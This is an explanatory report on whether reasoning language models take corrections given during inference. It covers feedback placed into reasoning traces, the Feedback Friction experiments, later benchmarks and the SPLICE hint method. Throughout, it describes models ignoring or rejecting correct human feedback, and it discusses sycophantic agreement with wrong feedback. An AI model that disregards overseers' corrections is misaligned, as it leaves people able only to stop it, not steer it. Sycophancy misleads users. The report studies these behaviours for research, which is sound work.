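# Can reasoning models be made more receptive to human feedback during inference?

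## How a reasoning model works and what it means for it to take a correction

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. It uses this chain of thought, or reasoning trace, like scratch paper to restate the problem, try an approach, check a result and sometimes start over. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says a trace can run from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands, so a model can spend minutes on a hard problem. During that time, a user may notice a mistake or remember a fact that the question left out, and want to tell the model without starting again.

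Feedback here means any outside message meant to correct or guide the model, whether it comes from a person or from another model standing in for one. This report concerns feedback given during inference, when a trained model works on a task and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts feedback by when it takes effect. During inference, a remark that step 3 contains an error redirects only the current attempt, whereas in training the same remark can permanently change the weights.

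Much of the interest in correcting a model as it reasons comes from the oversight of AI systems. If a model reasons in readable text, a person can in principle spot a problem and intervene before the model answers or acts. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, imagine an overseer who steers the reasoning in a safer direction instead of shutting it down. But if the model carries on as before when a person points out an error, the person can only stop it. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) found that models often ignore correct solutions they are given, and concludes that they are also prone to disregard human intervention. That conclusion goes further than the result, which concerns problems with known solutions, but a model that ignores a full solution seems unlikely to respond better to a vague warning.

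### One token at a time

A language model reads all the text in front of it, its context, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of many small steps, which *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) writes as a sum of logarithms:

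$$\log P(w_1 \dots w_n \mid c) = \log P(w_1 \mid c) + \log P(w_2 \mid c, w_1) + \dots + \log P(w_n \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model assigns, $c$ is the context, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of the passage in order. Each token's probability depends on the context and all the tokens before it.

Suppose a model is asked how many rolls a baker has left after filling 17 trays with 6 rolls each and selling 45 rolls. The right answer is 102 − 45 = 57. If the model writes "17 × 6 = 112", that text becomes part of the context that every later token depends on, and the most likely continuation is "112 − 45 = 67".

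A reasoning model usually puts one marker at the start of its trace and another at the end, and the answer follows the closing marker. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a typical arrangement in which an instruction tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and training rewards it for doing so. Some models use other formats. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, keep their reasoning in separate "analysis" messages. The markers let an application hide the trace from the user. They also let software cut the trace short, because inserting the closing marker early pushes the model to answer.

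For the purpose of prediction, though, question, trace and answer form one sequence. Nothing in it records which tokens the model produced and which ones somebody typed, apart from the markers and the wording. This is why inserted text can change what follows. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, write the procedure in two stages:

$$M(q) \mapsto r_{:X}, \qquad M(q, r_{:X}, u) \mapsto (r'_{X:}, a')$$

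The model $M$ works on the question $q$ until its trace reaches the point $X$. Someone then adds an update $u$, a message that changes the task or supplies a fact. Using the question, the partial trace and the update, the model writes a new remainder of the trace $r'$ and a new answer $a'$.

The change may not be the one the writer intended. A message such as "17 × 6 = 112 is wrong" puts the string "17 × 6 = 112" into the context a second time, and language models tend strongly to copy from their context. The words "is wrong" work against this tendency. *Feedback That Backfires* measures the net effect as a "corrective gain", which is how much the log-probability of a failed action falls once the context records both the action and its failure. A negative gain means that the record made a repeat more likely.

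### Training that rewards solitary work

Two kinds of training produce most reasoning models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example texts by raising the probability it assigns to each next token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn reward more likely. RL suits mathematics and programming because a program can check the final answer against a key or run the code on test cases. DeepSeek's reward for such tasks depended on the answer's correctness and format, and did not constrain the reasoning steps before the answer.

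DeepSeek used an RL method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. The model makes a group of attempts at each question, 16 in DeepSeek's case. Attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and GRPO converts the reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at the baker's problem reach 57 and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones. A clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update, and a penalty keeps the model close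 to a reference copy of itself. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, no attempt stands out from the group and the comparison yields nothing to learn from.

DeepSeek trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by RL alone. It trained its main model, DeepSeek-R1, by alternating SFT and RL. The first round of SFT used a few thousand readable traces. After a round of RL, the second round of SFT used selected outputs mixed with other material (about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated). The second and last round of RL added reward models, which are models trained to score answers roughly as people would.

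Models trained this way do reconsider. The word "wait" suddenly became more common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces partway through training, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of a change of course. But the model's own earlier text triggers these changes. Li and Goyal call this regime "solo-reasoning" because the model learns from traces written entirely by one author, so another party's words in the middle of a trace are unlike anything in its training. Models that use tools are an exception, since they read search results and program output between stretches of thought. Still, a model trained without interjections has never been rewarded for responding to one. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) also describes current open reasoning models as trained on single turns, with one question and one reply.

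Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, call the products of such training "effective solvers but poor revisers", and offer a mathematical reason. RL concentrates probability on few outputs. The chance that two independent answers to a question $x$ coincide is the sum of the squared probabilities, and it has a floor:

$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)^2 \ge \exp(-\mathcal{H}(q))$$

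where $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ and $\mathcal{H}(q)$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. If a model gives 67 with probability 0.9, a second try repeats it at least 81% of the time. The argument assumes that the second try takes no account of what happened in between, so it explains why a model that disregards feedback repeats itself. Why the model disregards the feedback is a separate matter.

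### Four places where a correction can enter

The most familiar place for a correction is after the finished answer. The model has replied "67 rolls", the user writes back "17 × 6 is 102, not 112", and the model starts a fresh trace with the question, its old answer and the message in its context. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement, repeated over several rounds. Whether the model also has its old trace depends on the product. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 did not, by default, receive the reasoning from earlier turns, but the GPT-5.6 models do. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* likewise lists older Claude models that dropped earlier reasoning from the context and newer ones that keep it. So when the correction arrives, the model may have its answer of 67 rolls in context without the faulty multiplication that led to it.

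A user can also send a new message while the model is still thinking. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* reports that ChatGPT has an "Update" button that lets people add context to a long-running query. Developers can do something similar with the GPT-6 models. The correction about 17 × 6 goes into a queue, the server finishes the piece of output in progress, and a new response begins with the correction included. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* warns that "accepted" means only that the message is in the queue, not that the model has acted on it.

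Someone who controls the software running the model can write inside the trace. The software stops the model after "17 × 6 = 112", appends the correction and lets the model continue, all before the closing marker. The insertion may carry a label identifying it as the user's, or it may imitate the model's own voice ("Wait, 17 × 6 is 102"). Wu and colleagues mostly work this way, partly because some models handle a user message in the middle of their reasoning badly. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, supports only one block of thinking and often loses the format when a user's turn interrupts it. The method needs open weights or something close to them. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that Claude's users see at most a summary of the reasoning, that the full version is sent encrypted, and that the server ignores any text a developer writes into a thinking block whose contents it has left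 out.

The user can also edit what the model wrote instead of sending a message. They change 112 to 102, delete whatever depended on the old figure, and have the model continue from "17 × 6 = 102". *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for the model's visible response, and with an open model the same operation works on the trace. The model then has no instruction to interpret and no wrong number to copy. However, commercial services are restricting some of these edits. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a developer who alters the conversation before a block of reasoning gets an error or must let the model continue without that block. Anthropic's reason is that such edits can assist distillation, the practice of training another model on Claude's output without permission.

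### Four ways a correction can fail

Suppose the context contains the correction "17 × 6 is 102, not 112", but the model still answers 67. If the trace never mentions the correction and goes straight on to "112 − 45", the model overlooked it. If the trace disputes the correction because the earlier working gave 112, the model rejected it as wrong. Wu and colleagues call this second failure "self-doubt", though the model doubts the update and returns to its original line of reasoning.

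With a vaguer correction, such as "you carried the wrong digit", the model may misunderstand and, for example, look for the fault in the subtraction and change a correct step. Choi and colleagues list such damage to correct work among the common failures of ordinary feedback. Finally, the model may accept the correction in words but not apply it. It may write that 17 × 6 is indeed 102 and then still report 67, or make a new mistake between 102 and the answer. *AhaPro* (2026) makes a related distinction between models that detect a conflict in their own reasoning but never find a better idea and those that find one but do not adopt it.

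A model is not resisting correction if it cannot work out what "you carried the wrong digit" refers to, or if it accepts 102 and then gets 102 − 45 wrong. It may simply lack the ability. One check is to put the corrected fact into the question from the start ("17 trays hold 102 rolls in all") and see whether the model reaches 57. If it cannot, making it more receptive to feedback would not help. If it can, the problem is in how it handles corrections, though that is also partly a matter of skill, because the model has to reconcile two conflicting figures in a long text. The trace helps to tell these cases apart, but imperfectly, because the steps a model writes down are not always the ones that determine its answer. The feedback itself can also be at fault, so Jiang and colleagues separate resistance from feedback that was wrong, ambiguous or irrelevant.

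### Right and wrong feedback

A model that always did what it was told, and had the skill to do it, would never fail in any of these ways. But it would not catch its user's mistakes, so any measure of how well a model takes corrections must also test how it responds to wrong ones.

| | The model accepts | The model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Right feedback:** the model has 112, the user says 102 | Answers 57 | Answers 67 |
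| **Wrong feedback:** the model has 102, the user says 112 | Answers 67 | Answers 57 |

Receptiveness, in the upper row, is the share of cases with correct feedback in which the model accepts the correction and carries it through to its answer. Robustness to misleading feedback, in the lower row, is the share of cases with wrong feedback in which the model keeps to its correct line of reasoning. A model can score perfectly on receptiveness by always accepting feedback, or on robustness by always rejecting it, so neither score means much alone. Training that improves one may also worsen the other.

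Sycophancy means agreeing with a user because the user said so, whether or not the user is right, so it can just as easily produce the 57 in the upper left of the table as the 67 in the lower left. A model that accepts a false hint planted in its own reasoning trace is misled but not sycophantic, because it isn't deferring to a user. To detect sycophancy, researchers vary what the user says while keeping the task the same, or ask for the model's view and then disagree with it.

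Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, note that the definition of sycophancy remains contested. They separate substantive sycophancy, in which the model's judgement shifts towards the user's, from social sycophancy, which covers manners such as praise and validation. Substantive sycophancy is the kind that matters for corrections. Isley and colleagues also use "receptiveness" in a different sense, taken from social psychology, for language that shows willingness to engage with an opposing view. A reply that thanks the user for checking and politely explains why 17 × 6 is still 102 would be receptive in their sense, even though it rejects the feedback.

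### Models in the place of people

In most experiments on these questions, the "user" is another language model. The usual reason, given by Liu and colleagues, is that collecting feedback from people over many turns is expensive and hard to organise. A language model can comment on thousands of wrong answers overnight. In training, which involves even more attempts, the feedback may be only a signal from a reward model.

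The substitution makes some sense because the model under test receives only text, with no other evidence of who wrote it. But a stand-in's feedback differs in quality from a person's. Jiang and colleagues and Choi and colleagues give their stand-ins the correct answer, which the stand-ins use to find the error but must not simply reveal. A person supervising a model on a hard problem often doesn't have the answer, and may be terse, point at the wrong line, or be unsure whether there is an error at all. Experiments with well-informed stand-ins therefore give models better feedback than many real users could, which makes any failures harder to blame on the feedback.

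## Ten rounds of near-perfect feedback

*Feedback Friction*, by Jiang and colleagues, tests how much a model can improve with very good feedback. One language model, the solver, attempts a question. If its answer is wrong, a second model, the feedback model, compares the attempt with the true answer and comments on the mistake without revealing the answer. The solver then tries again. In the paper's example, the solver has to work out how many golf balls Michael has left if he starts with 58, loses 23 on Tuesday and loses 2 more on Wednesday. It calculates 58 − 23 = 35, but then subtracts 2 from 58 and answers 56. The feedback model points out that the 2 should be subtracted from 35, and the solver's second answer is 33.

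The loop runs until the solver answers correctly or has retried ten times. Each new prompt contains the question, all the solver's earlier answers and the comment on each. Formatting the same material as a conversation made little difference.

The solver retries only the questions it got wrong, so its score after each round is the share of questions solved so far and can never fall. The experiment measures receptiveness but not robustness to misleading feedback, because no feedback challenges the solver's correct answers.

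### The feedback, the tasks and the solvers

Jiang and colleagues compare three levels of feedback. The simplest is only a statement that the answer was wrong. At the middle level, the model solving the problem is given the correct answer, and a worked solution if one exists, and writes a comment on its own attempt. At the best level, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini writes the comment using the same material. A filter replaces the final answer with "[masked]" wherever it appears, including the letter of the correct option in multiple-choice questions.

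The nine tasks all have answers that a program or another model can check:

- AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition) and MATH-500, also mathematics
- TriviaQA and PopQA, which ask for facts
- MMLU and MMLU Pro, multiple-choice tests across many subjects
- GPQA, 198 hard multiple-choice questions in science
- multiplication of two five-digit numbers, in ordinary arithmetic and in base 16

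The solvers, released between December 2024 and April 2025, were Meta's Llama-3.3 70B, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Only Claude 3.7 with extended thinking is a reasoning model in the sense used here, so most of the evidence comes from models that write their working in the answer itself.

The Llama models clearly used the content of the feedback. With GPT-4.1 mini's comments, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Llama-4-Scout gained 33.3 points from the same change. On GPQA, the three Llama models gained between 6.6 and 13.1 points, and Llama-4-Maverick reached 96.5%.

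### Where the scores level off

Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. Jiang and colleagues judge the final level against a target accuracy, which is the score of an ideal solver that takes in all the feedback. They refer to their error analysis for the calculation, but it contains no formula. The likeliest reading is that the target adds back every question whose failure they blame on the solver:

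$$\text{target} = \text{Acc}_{10} + \rho\,(1 - \text{Acc}_{10})$$

Here $\text{Acc}_{10}$ is the share of questions solved by the end and $\rho$ is the share of the remaining errors attributed to "feedback resistance". Some of the published figures fit this reading. For Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, resistance accounts for 85.7% of the remaining errors on GPQA, which equals 6 out of 7. Six of GPQA's 198 questions is 3%, the bottom of the paper's range for the gap on that benchmark.

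Even the best solvers ended 15–25% below the target on AIME (about five to seven problems) and 3–8% below it on GPQA (between 6 and 16 questions). Both Claude solvers scored nearly perfectly on ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no solver passed 20% on the base-16 version.

The target depends on the assumption that a comment good enough for an ideal solver is good enough for a real one. But a real solver told to "use the perpendicular bisectors" may not be able to do the geometry. If the formula above is right, the distance from the target is the number of resistance errors divided by the number of questions. The plateau below the target and the dominance of resistance among the errors would then be the same finding, and both would depend on how well the errors were sorted.

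### What counts as resistance

OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the failed exchanges. It received the first rounds of each exchange along with the best available solution and assigned one of six labels, which the paper merges into three groups.

| Task | Solver | Resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |
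| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

The feedback was worse when the feedback model had less information. AIME and GPQA come with full solutions, but TriviaQA and MMLU Pro supply only the final answer, and on those two, poor feedback accounts for a quarter or more of the remaining errors. Two human annotators checked samples of o4-mini's labels and agreed with them 96% of the time.

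That agreement shows that people and o4-mini apply the labels in the same way, but not that the labels distinguish a solver that won't accept a correction from one that can't carry it out. One of the six labels, "too complicated", was for problems beyond the solver's knowledge. Yet o4-mini apparently never used it on AIME, where it labelled every remaining error as resistance, even though these are competition problems that the solver had failed repeatedly. The definition of the resistance label is broad enough to explain this. It covers any model that "fails to incorporate feedback properly", which includes both a solver that ignores a comment and one that acts on it but gets the next step wrong.

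One of the paper's examples looks like the second kind. The problem is to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner, which is 1/2. Llama-4-Scout answered 1/4 because it took the region near the centre to be a rectangle half as long and half as wide. GPT-4.1 mini explained that slanting lines, the perpendicular bisectors between the centre and the corners, form the boundary. Llama-4-Scout agreed and restated the point correctly. On its next attempt it started from the bisectors but made a mistake working out the region they enclose, and got 1/4 again.

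Another example that the paper presents as resistance to feedback could equally be robustness to misleading feedback. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama-4-Scout chose wheat and cited the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The answer key had a different cereal, so GPT-4.1 mini told the solver to look again at the historical timeline, and it chose wheat again. The Third Agricultural Revolution is also called the Green Revolution, and histories of it usually start with Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico.

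Jiang and colleagues did not try putting the corrected step in the question from the start, which would settle such cases. Their base-16 multiplication task comes closest to that test. The filter hid only the final sum and left the partial products visible, so a solver with good feedback mainly had to add them up. Scores still stayed under 20%, which suggests weak base-16 arithmetic more than resistance to feedback.

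Other results count against inability as a general explanation. If some questions were too hard, different models should get stuck on the same ones. This was partly true on AIME, where all three Llama models failed 5 of the 14 problems that at least one of them failed. The overlap was smaller on GPQA (2 of 29) and five-digit multiplication (1 of 141).

The solver may also be copying its earlier wrong answers, all of which are in its prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* measured this effect in small models that call software tools. After a failed call and its error message were added to the record, the log-probability of writing exactly the same call again rose by 17.38 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 35 million. That call was never the models' most likely output before the failure, but it was on 19% of items afterwards. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call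 in the text, regardless of the message next to it. Larger models writing long answers may copy less, but when a model repeats an old answer after being corrected, the transcript alone doesn't show whether copying was the cause.

### Forcing the solver to try something else

If a solver keeps returning to its old answer, one remedy is to make its output more varied. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick.

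The first changes the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the likeliest one. At temperature $T$, the probability of each possible next token $w$ becomes

$$P_T(w) = \frac{P(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v P(v)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all possible tokens $v$. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, and at 1 it follows the model's own probabilities. The experiment began at 0 and added 0.15 each round, so the first retry ran at 0.15, the second at 0.3 and the ninth at 1.35.

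This helped very little by itself. One possible reason is how the formula changes the odds between tokens. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and its only rival 0.1. At temperature 0.15, the odds in favour of the first token are about two million to one, so the first retry hardly differs from the original setting. At 1.35, they are about five to one, and the software picks unlikely tokens throughout the answer, including in steps that were correct. In the logs, answers became more varied in the later rounds, but there are far more wrong answers than right ones, and the variety seldom led to the correct answer.

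The second method keeps the rising temperature and adds a filter:

1. The solver writes 25 answers to the question.
2. The software discards every answer that matches one from an earlier round, since the loop continues only while the solver is wrong.
3. It picks one of the remaining answers at random as the solver's next attempt.
4. If nothing remains, it picks at random from the original 25.

This did better than temperature alone on both multiple-choice and open questions, but every task stayed below its target. The size of the improvement varied between tasks. The filter only rules out answers already found to be wrong. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ruling out ten leaves 990. The filter should be powerful on multiple-choice questions, because each round removes an option. Where it still failed, the 25 samples probably contained only options the solver had already tried.

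The filter also doesn't change how receptive the solver is to feedback. Software outside the model discards the repeated answers, and it would need only a signal of whether each answer was right, not written feedback.

### Confidence, familiarity and difficulty

Jiang and colleagues also looked for what makes a solver hold on to an answer. In the two main versions of their paper, they reach different conclusions about confidence.

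The first version, from June 2025, measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in the solver's first answer:

$$\text{confidence} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q)\right)$$

where $q$ is the question, $a_t$ is token number $t$ of the answer, $a_{<t}$ is everything before it and $n$ is the number of tokens. On five-digit multiplication, this measure predicted neither the final accuracy of the two Llama-4 models nor how much they improved. The first version therefore rules out confidence as a cause.

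The second version, dated 21 September 2025, is the one accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It keeps the token measure in an appendix, where high confidence goes with being right at the start but says little about later improvement. Its main text uses semantic entropy instead. To compute this, the software samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates

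$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the samples in group $j$. If all the samples agree, the entropy is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is about 0.69. By this measure, Llama-3.3 and Llama-4-Scout improved less on questions where they were more confident. The abstract that Jiang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings repeats this finding, so it is their current position.

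The two results can both be true. "67 rolls are left" and "The baker has 67" are the same answer in different words, so a model that is certain of the number may still spread its token probabilities over many wordings. Semantic entropy ignores the wording. The semantic entropy result also fits the argument of Liu and colleagues that a model with low entropy tends to repeat itself. But some of the difference may arise because confident answers are probably right more often to begin with, which leaves less room for improvement.

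The later version also reports that solvers answered yes more than 95% of the time when asked whether they understood the feedback, and about as often when asked whether they had changed their view. The feedback was still in the model's context, so yes was an easy answer to give, and the rectangle problem shows that it may have little effect on the next attempt.

Familiarity with the subject made no consistent difference. Jiang and colleagues estimated it for PopQA from Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often a topic appeared in Llama-3.3's training data. They also had Llama-3.3 answer each question 100 times and grouped the questions by how often it was right. In the hardest group, where it was right at most 10% of the time, feedback raised its accuracy from 3.4% to 81.0% on GPQA, from 4.1% to 75.4% on TriviaQA and from 8.6% to 69.6% on MMLU Pro. Feedback usually worked even on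 questions the model almost never solved alone, and the friction is in the quarter or so that it still got wrong.

Problem difficulty did not predict resistance to feedback either. Llama-4-Scout began at 2.2% on five-digit multiplication and 0.9% on six-digit multiplication, but it improved more on the six-digit problems.

### Later tests, up to the models of 2026

Some of the same solvers improved much more in a test with more explicit feedback. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, from law essays to mathematics, and scores each answer against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. Models had up to five attempts at each problem, and between attempts they received the items they had failed. The share of problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet met every item rose from 8.4% to 93.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's share rose from 8.1% to 91.4%. Claude Opus 4.1 reached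 98.4%. Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick reached only 64.3% and 59.2%, and GPT-5, which started higher than most at 27.5%, ended at 79.0%.

A failed checklist item is close to an instruction about what the answer should contain, whereas a comment on a mathematical error leaves the model to find the right result. When Lee and colleagues passed on only half of the items, models addressed those but still struggled with the rest. This suggests that models follow explicit requests well and that friction arises mostly when feedback leaves them something to work out. Somewhat newer models still have trouble in that setting. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 made only limited use of a teacher's comments over several turns.

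The tests on models released in 2026 use either fewer rounds or less detailed feedback than Jiang and colleagues did. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the closest in design. It tested six models, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and let each submit up to 999 answers to a task. In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether it was right, or given a partial score on the medical benchmark. In the other, it was told only "Your answer has been saved". Both conditions count a task as solved if any submission was right. The figures below are the percentage points gained between the first submission and the best level reached.

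| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 |

The effect of feedback on eventual success was statistically significant only for the first two. Gains plateaued here too, with models that received feedback making 90% of their gain within three to five submissions on four of the benchmarks, and within 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of this plateau may come from runs cut short by a separate model, which ended any run in which at least three submissions in a row meant the same thing. McFadyen and colleagues also gave models no help in finding their mistakes, since their feedback was equivalent to the plainest grade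 in *Feedback Friction*.

The results look better with written feedback and a single round of revision. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a large and a small model revise flawed answers with and without an outside comment on the flaw. For naturally occurring flaws, the comment raised the share fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. The large model would have found most of the flaws without the comment, so its 89% overstates the comment's effect.

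*RSI-PDEbench* (2026) includes the newest models in any of these tests. Agents write programs to solve partial differential equations and get numerical results back. With repeated attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 196 of 210 cases, GPT-6.1 passed 193 and the older GPT-5.5 passed 104. Working in rounds added roughly 57 to 130 passes over a single run. Several models again gained quickly and then levelled off, partly because they resubmitted unchanged programs. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 also had few cases left to pass.

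More informative messages do not always help. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro worked with several tools, and the reliable one changed partway through without warning. Normally a failed tool returned only a failure signal. In a second set of runs, the message identified the tool as temporarily unavailable but did not name one that worked. One model's score for switching to the reliable tool went from 0.06 to 0.05, and the other's average went from 0.36 to 0.34. The clearer message changed how the models failed, but they adapted no better. The second set had only five runs for one model and four for the other.

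## Correct hints inserted into the model's own reasoning

Even the best comments in *Feedback Friction* left the solver to find the right result. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* instead placed the complete worked solution, including the final answer, inside the model's reasoning trace, so the model only had to recognise the solution as right and repeat its answer.

The experiment used AIME 2024 and three reasoning models. A Llama model with 70 billion weights and a Qwen model with 7 billion had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. DeepScaleR, with 1.5 billion, had learned by RL. Each model first worked on a problem alone. The software then split its trace into "thoughts", starting a new one at each "Wait" or "Alternatively", and built a prompt for every point between thoughts:

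$$P_t = R_{[:t]} \oplus V \oplus Y$$

Here $R_{[:t]}$ is the question and the trace up to the end of thought $t$, $Y$ is the worked solution, and $\oplus$ joins the pieces. $V$ is a short opening phrase that imitates the model's style. It is "Okay, so" if the solution comes at the start of the trace, and "Alternatively," if it comes later. The model continued from the end of the solution, and the text did not indicate that somebody else had written that part.

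The models often doubted the solution or discarded it, and sometimes reasoned for thousands of tokens more before giving a wrong answer. They accepted it consistently in only two cases. In one, DeepScaleR accepted the solution to a geometry problem wherever it was inserted after the 17th thought, perhaps because the model had to work on the problem for a while before it could follow the argument. On the last problem of the second AIME paper, where the answer is 315, none of the models accepted the solution with confidence. Nearly 3,000 tokens after reading it, one model cited a lack of time and wrote, "I think the initial calculation of 315 might be correct".

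The paper has no table of acceptance rates, so it is hard to tell how often models rejected the inserted solution. Its charts mostly count the tokens written after the insertion, and a long continuation can still end in the right answer. On most problems, the Llama model wrote a great deal even when it accepted the solution, which is good behavior if it was checking the solution first.

The wording may also have made the models less likely to accept the solution. In these traces, "Alternatively" introduces another idea to try, often after several have failed, so a model could reasonably treat what follows as another guess. The experiment did not compare other opening phrases or insert wrong solutions. It covered only one benchmark and only small or distilled models. The paper names better receptiveness to outside suggestions as the next aim.

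### A tutor that cuts the trace and adds a hint

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) encountered the same resistance in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* while trying to teach a small model to solve olympiad problems by imitating a larger model's traces. The larger model failed on many of the problems, so their method, SPLICE, repairs the failed traces with hints. This works only if the larger model follows the hints.

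SPLICE involves three models. The demonstrator, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, writes the traces. The tutor, which is Google's Gemini 2.5 in three sizes, has a human-written reference solution to each problem. The student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, takes no part until the traces are finished. For each problem, the loop runs as follows:

1. The tutor breaks the reference solution into an ordered list of small steps.
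2. The demonstrator reasons and writes out a solution.
3. The tutor judges the written solution five times. If all five verdicts are favourable, the trace enters the dataset.
4. Otherwise, the tutor marks each step on its list as correct, incorrect or missing in the demonstrator's solution.
5. The software cuts the trace after its last useful paragraph. A useful paragraph might derive a correct step, set a sensible subgoal, find an error or propose a new angle. One that only restates earlier work doesn't count.
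6. The tutor writes a hint about the first step that is not yet correct, the software adds it at the cut, and the demonstrator continues from there.

The loop stops after 15 calls to the demonstrator. The cut removes the demonstrator's failed solution from its later inputs, which leaves it less to copy. The finished trace also reads as one continuous argument, with no record of the mistake or of a conversation with a tutor.

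The strength of the hint, $\ell$, runs from 0 to 4 and depends on progress:

$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ \ell_{t-1}-1) & \text{if } v_t > V_{t-1} \\ \min(4,\ \ell_{t-1}+1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v_t$ is the number of correct steps in the latest solution and $V_{t-1}$ is the highest number in any earlier one. Both $\ell$ and $V$ start at 0. A first solution with at least one correct step therefore gets a hint of level 0, and one with none gets level 1. The tutor reaches level 4 only after at least four solutions without progress. Mahdavi and colleagues compare each solution with the best so far because the count can fall from one round to the next, for instance when the demonstrator ignores a hint and drifts off course.

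### One hint at five strengths

The tutor's instructions illustrate the levels with a problem about a whole number $k$, which the formulas imply is $(y+C)^3/y$. The number is "cube-free", meaning that no prime divides it three times. If $v_p(n)$ is the number of times the prime $p$ divides $n$ (so $v_3(18) = 2$), then every prime $p$ must satisfy

$$v_p(k) = 3v_p(y+C) - v_p(y) \le 2$$

The table paraphrases the example hints for levels 0 to 3. The instructions give no example for level 4, so the last row is an illustration.

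| Level | What the hint reveals | The hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The next goal | Use the fact that $k$ is cube-free to find a restriction that rules out the remaining case. |
| 1 | The claim to establish | Take a prime that divides the key expression and write down the exact inequality it must satisfy. |
| 2 | A method | Apply the inequality to a prime $p$ that divides $y+C$, work out what else $p$ divides, and take care when $v_p(y) = v_p(C)$. |
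| 3 | An outline of the whole argument | Show that $p$ divides $y$ and $C$. If $v_p(y) = v_p(C)$, then $v_p(y+C)$ must be larger than both, which contradicts the inequality. |
| 4 | The step itself, worked out | Since $p$ divides $y+C$, $3v_p(y+C)$ is at least 3. The inequality then makes $v_p(y)$ at least 1, so $p$ divides $y$ and therefore also $C$. |

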